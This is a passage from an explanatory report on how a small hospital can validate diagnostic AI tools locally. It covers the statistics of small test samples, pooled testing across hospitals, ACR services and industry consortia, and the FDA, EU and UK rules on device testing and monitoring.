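
The limited evidence behind authorised devices strengthens the case for local testing. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three devices for clinical effectiveness. Northfield can therefore infer little from authorisation alone about how a tool will perform in use.

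But a small hospital like Northfield would need almost four years to collect the 139 cases required to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points. The 38 cases it could collect in one year would be a weak test. If the hospital accepted any tool that found at least 80% of them, a tool with a true sensitivity of 75% would still pass about 23% of the time.

A small test can reliably detect a large failure, though. The kidney model was supposed to have a specificity of 69%. At that specificity, the chance of it flagging ten healthy children in a row would have been less than 1 in 100,000, so testing ten would have been enough to reveal the problem with the files.

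This suggests dividing the work between individual hospitals and groups of them. Every hospital should run the benchmark cases, count its pairs and run the tool silently for a few weeks, because faults in files, links and timing are specific to each site and easy to find. Groups of similar hospitals can pool their cases to estimate sensitivity and calibration precisely. Four hospitals the size of Northfield would together collect about 152 cases in a year. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same machines and order OCT for similar reasons, so each should still publish its own counts.

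Awais and Rehman propose a similar minimum standard for hospitals without data scientists. The department assembles a representative set of local cases, compares the tool with its radiologists or a better reference, and checks the results on its main scanners and protocols. Afterwards it tracks alerts, overrides, disputed cases and equipment changes. They suggest a small team with a radiologist, someone from IT, a medical physicist, a safety lead and a contact at the vendor. A hospital with two radiologists may struggle to meet even this standard.

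Shared services could help with part of this work. The American College of Radiology runs three that Awais and Rehman describe: AI-LAB, where hospitals can evaluate models on their own data; Assess-AI, a registry that tracks how imaging AI performs in use; and ARCH-AI, a quality programme for departments that buy and run such tools. PACS-AI can run the same packaged model on several hospitals' archives without moving any patient data. In August 2026, twelve US health systems that treat nearly 20 million patients a year formed a consortium with Aidoc, a company that sells diagnostic AI. They plan to share evidence and lessons on governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). Because Aidoc is a founder, the consortium has useful access to the software but is a poor substitute for an independent test. None of these services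 removes the need for paired data, and a registry that records one scan per case would help Northfield little.

### Rules in the US, the EU and the UK

In draft guidance, the US FDA says that test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the development data. It says at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate" and asks for results by site and equipment. The draft does not call for a test by each buyer. The FDA also doesn't generally require a plan for monitoring performance when it clears a device through 510(k), its most common route, which compares the device with one already on the market. It may require a plan for new types of device and for those in the highest risk class.

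The draft is a set of recommendations, and final guidance would be too. The FDA put the final version in the lower-priority half of its list for fiscal 2026. AI is again among its priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

The rules on later changes are firmer because the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a manufacturer can describe planned changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make them without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

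According to Awais and Rehman, hospitals should expect to test a tool locally. They may also be able to change a cut-off, depending on the device's specifications and their own governance, but retraining the model almost always needs the vendor and a regulatory review. A correction for prevalence is safest as a setting that the manufacturer provides and documents. If there is no such setting, Northfield should ask before it changes anything.

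These rules are a poor fit for tools that hospitals build themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has called on Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic hospitals develop and use.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation before sale and a plan for monitoring the device afterwards, but it doesn't specify how many outside hospitals must test the device. Significant changes can need approval from a notified body, an organisation that certifies devices. A hospital that modifies a certified device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so Northfield could take on those duties if it retrained Anna's tool. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. It requires data that reflect the setting where the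 system will be used, and it requires hospitals to monitor the systems they run. Those requirements will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

In Great Britain, manufacturers have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale since June 2025, but these rules do not specify the number of test hospitals. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires the organisation that installs the software to assess the clinical risks and keep a written safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team met this requirement. The team ran a chest X-ray tool silently, then used the results to choose its settings and prepare the safety case.

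Monitoring across hospitals is still at an early stage. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, December 2026) reported that US regulators had no central way to track how more than 1,600 authorised AI devices perform after installation. The FDA has hired ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to develop one.
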